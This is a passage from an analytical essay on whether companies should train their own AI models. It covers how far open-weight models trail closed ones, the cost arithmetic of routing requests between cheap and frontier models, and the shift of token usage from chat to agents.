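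Traces are useful even to a company that never trains a model. Its engineers can look through them for common mistakes, then improve the agent's instructions, fix its tools and turn difficult cases into tests. These changes help a rented model immediately, and most carry over to the next one. Messer (2026) recommends something close to this in the title *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, where the harness is the software around a model. Companies should therefore keep their traces, but whether to train on them depends on how much a trained model would add to these cheaper improvements.

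### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The models that Turck wants companies to own would start from open weights, so the quality of those weights matters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis' index and cost 60% as much. The top four models were closed and the next four were open. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap was about four months of progress. Mozilla campaigns for open source, but both indexes come from other organisations.

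Mozilla also compared how long a task models can handle, using data from the research group METR. The length of a task here means how long it would take a skilled person. Open-weight models reached a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The length that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so at any one time they could handle tasks longer by a factor of

$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

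Mozilla considers both open-weight and closed models adequate for tasks of under eight hours, which covers much office work. It also found that open-weight models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast is fragile because one strong closed release can widen the gap again, and developers on both sides have released newer models since September.

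A custom model also falls further behind the frontier while its owner trains it. If its base is four months behind and training takes three months, it is about seven months behind in general ability when it launches. Thomson Reuters took three months to train Thomson and estimated the gain at up to seven months of progress. On these rough figures, training does little more than make up for the delay, which fits Thomson's near tie with Claude Opus 4.8 in law. A company would need a larger gain, or much lower running costs, to be clearly better off.

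Better open-weight models give a company a stronger starting point for custom training, but they also leave fewer tasks on which the untrained model is inadequate. Sequoia says training on open models was once "a treadmill" and cites the quality of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as a reason to start now. Companies still need to retrain on newer base models, though.

### How routing gives specialised models a place

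Companies can combine general and specialised models with routing software, which sends each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. It might send a simple question to a small model and a difficult one to a frontier model. Mills (2026) explains in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* that companies can set their own priorities, such as cost, speed, and which developers they trust with their data.

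Some routers judge a request's difficulty in advance. Others try the cheap model first, check the answer, and pass the request on if it fails. Let $c$ be the cost of the cheap model, $v$ the cost of checking, $C$ the cost of the frontier model, and $p$ the share of requests the cheap model gets right. If the check is reliable, trying the cheap model first saves money when

$$c + v + (1-p)\,C < C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c+v}{C}$$

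If the cheap model costs 1 cent, the check 2 cents and the frontier model 10 cents, the cheap model needs to succeed on 30% of requests to break even. Checking is easy for code that has tests and hard for legal advice, so the savings vary a lot between tasks.

Routing helps specialised models because they no longer have to be good at everything. Thomson got worse at coding during its training, but that does little harm if software sends coding requests elsewhere. CoCounsel already divides its work this way, with 5 to 10% going to Thomson.

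Developers of general-purpose models can still receive most of the money when custom models handle most requests. Suppose a router that picks the model in advance sends 700 of 1,000 requests to a custom model at 1 cent each and the rest to a frontier model at 10 cents each. The company's bill falls from $100 with the frontier model alone to $37, but $30 of that goes to the frontier developer. The gateway data show the same pattern on Vercel and OpenRouter, where open-weight models handle most of the tokens but closed models account for most of the spending.

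As at AT&T, most of the saving may come from switching models rather than from training. If an unmodified open-weight model could handle 600 of those requests at the same price, routing alone would cut the total to $46. Training would then save only another $9 per 1,000 requests, and that saving would have to cover the cost of the training.

Routing has become a common feature. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* lists versions from Vercel, Cursor, Databricks and Ramp, and Mills reports that the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion. Companies are also using models from more developers. A chart in Messer's article shows the share of enterprises running three or more model families rising from 68% to 81%. High-volume workloads on Vercel's gateway use more than 30 models on average, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*. But many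 of these are general models from different developers, so the trend is more a sign of companies choosing among developers than of specialisation.

Competition from open-weight models also benefits companies that keep renting models. Patience argues that open-weight models can limit what closed developers charge even if they don't win much of the market. Mills reports that average token costs had fallen sharply since May, partly because frontier developers cut prices to try to win back customers.

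### From chat windows to agents

The best-supported claim is that agents are taking over from chat. On OpenRouter, accounts that behave like agents sent 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. OpenRouter identifies these accounts by signs such as frequent tool use and short gaps between requests.

People still use chat, however. In October, an average agent request carried about 24 times as many tokens as a human one, mostly because agents reread earlier instructions, files and results. Agents accounted for only 21% of requests in November. Weekly use of OpenRouter grew from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens, so tokens from all other accounts still rose roughly tenfold. These figures don't include people using the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini apps.

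The newsletter essay *Own Your Intelligence* predicts that agents will increase the need for custom training and notes that one mistake can send a chain of decisions off course. If each of 12 steps has a 98% chance of going right and any mistake ruins the result, the job succeeds 78% of the time. With a 99% chance per step, it succeeds 89% of the time. Small gains in a model's grasp of company rules could therefore matter much more for an agent than for a chatbot.

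But many agents can notice a mistake and try again, as the coding agents did with Q. The essay itself predicts that most companies will keep renting frontier models for the foreseeable future.

Agents may tie companies more closely to the developers of general models. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that AI developers are moving from selling models to selling products built on them, which could lock in customers and let developers compete on more than price. Google's new Gemini agent, for example, automatically chooses which model to use. A company that relies on such a product for its daily work may have no easy way to add its own model.
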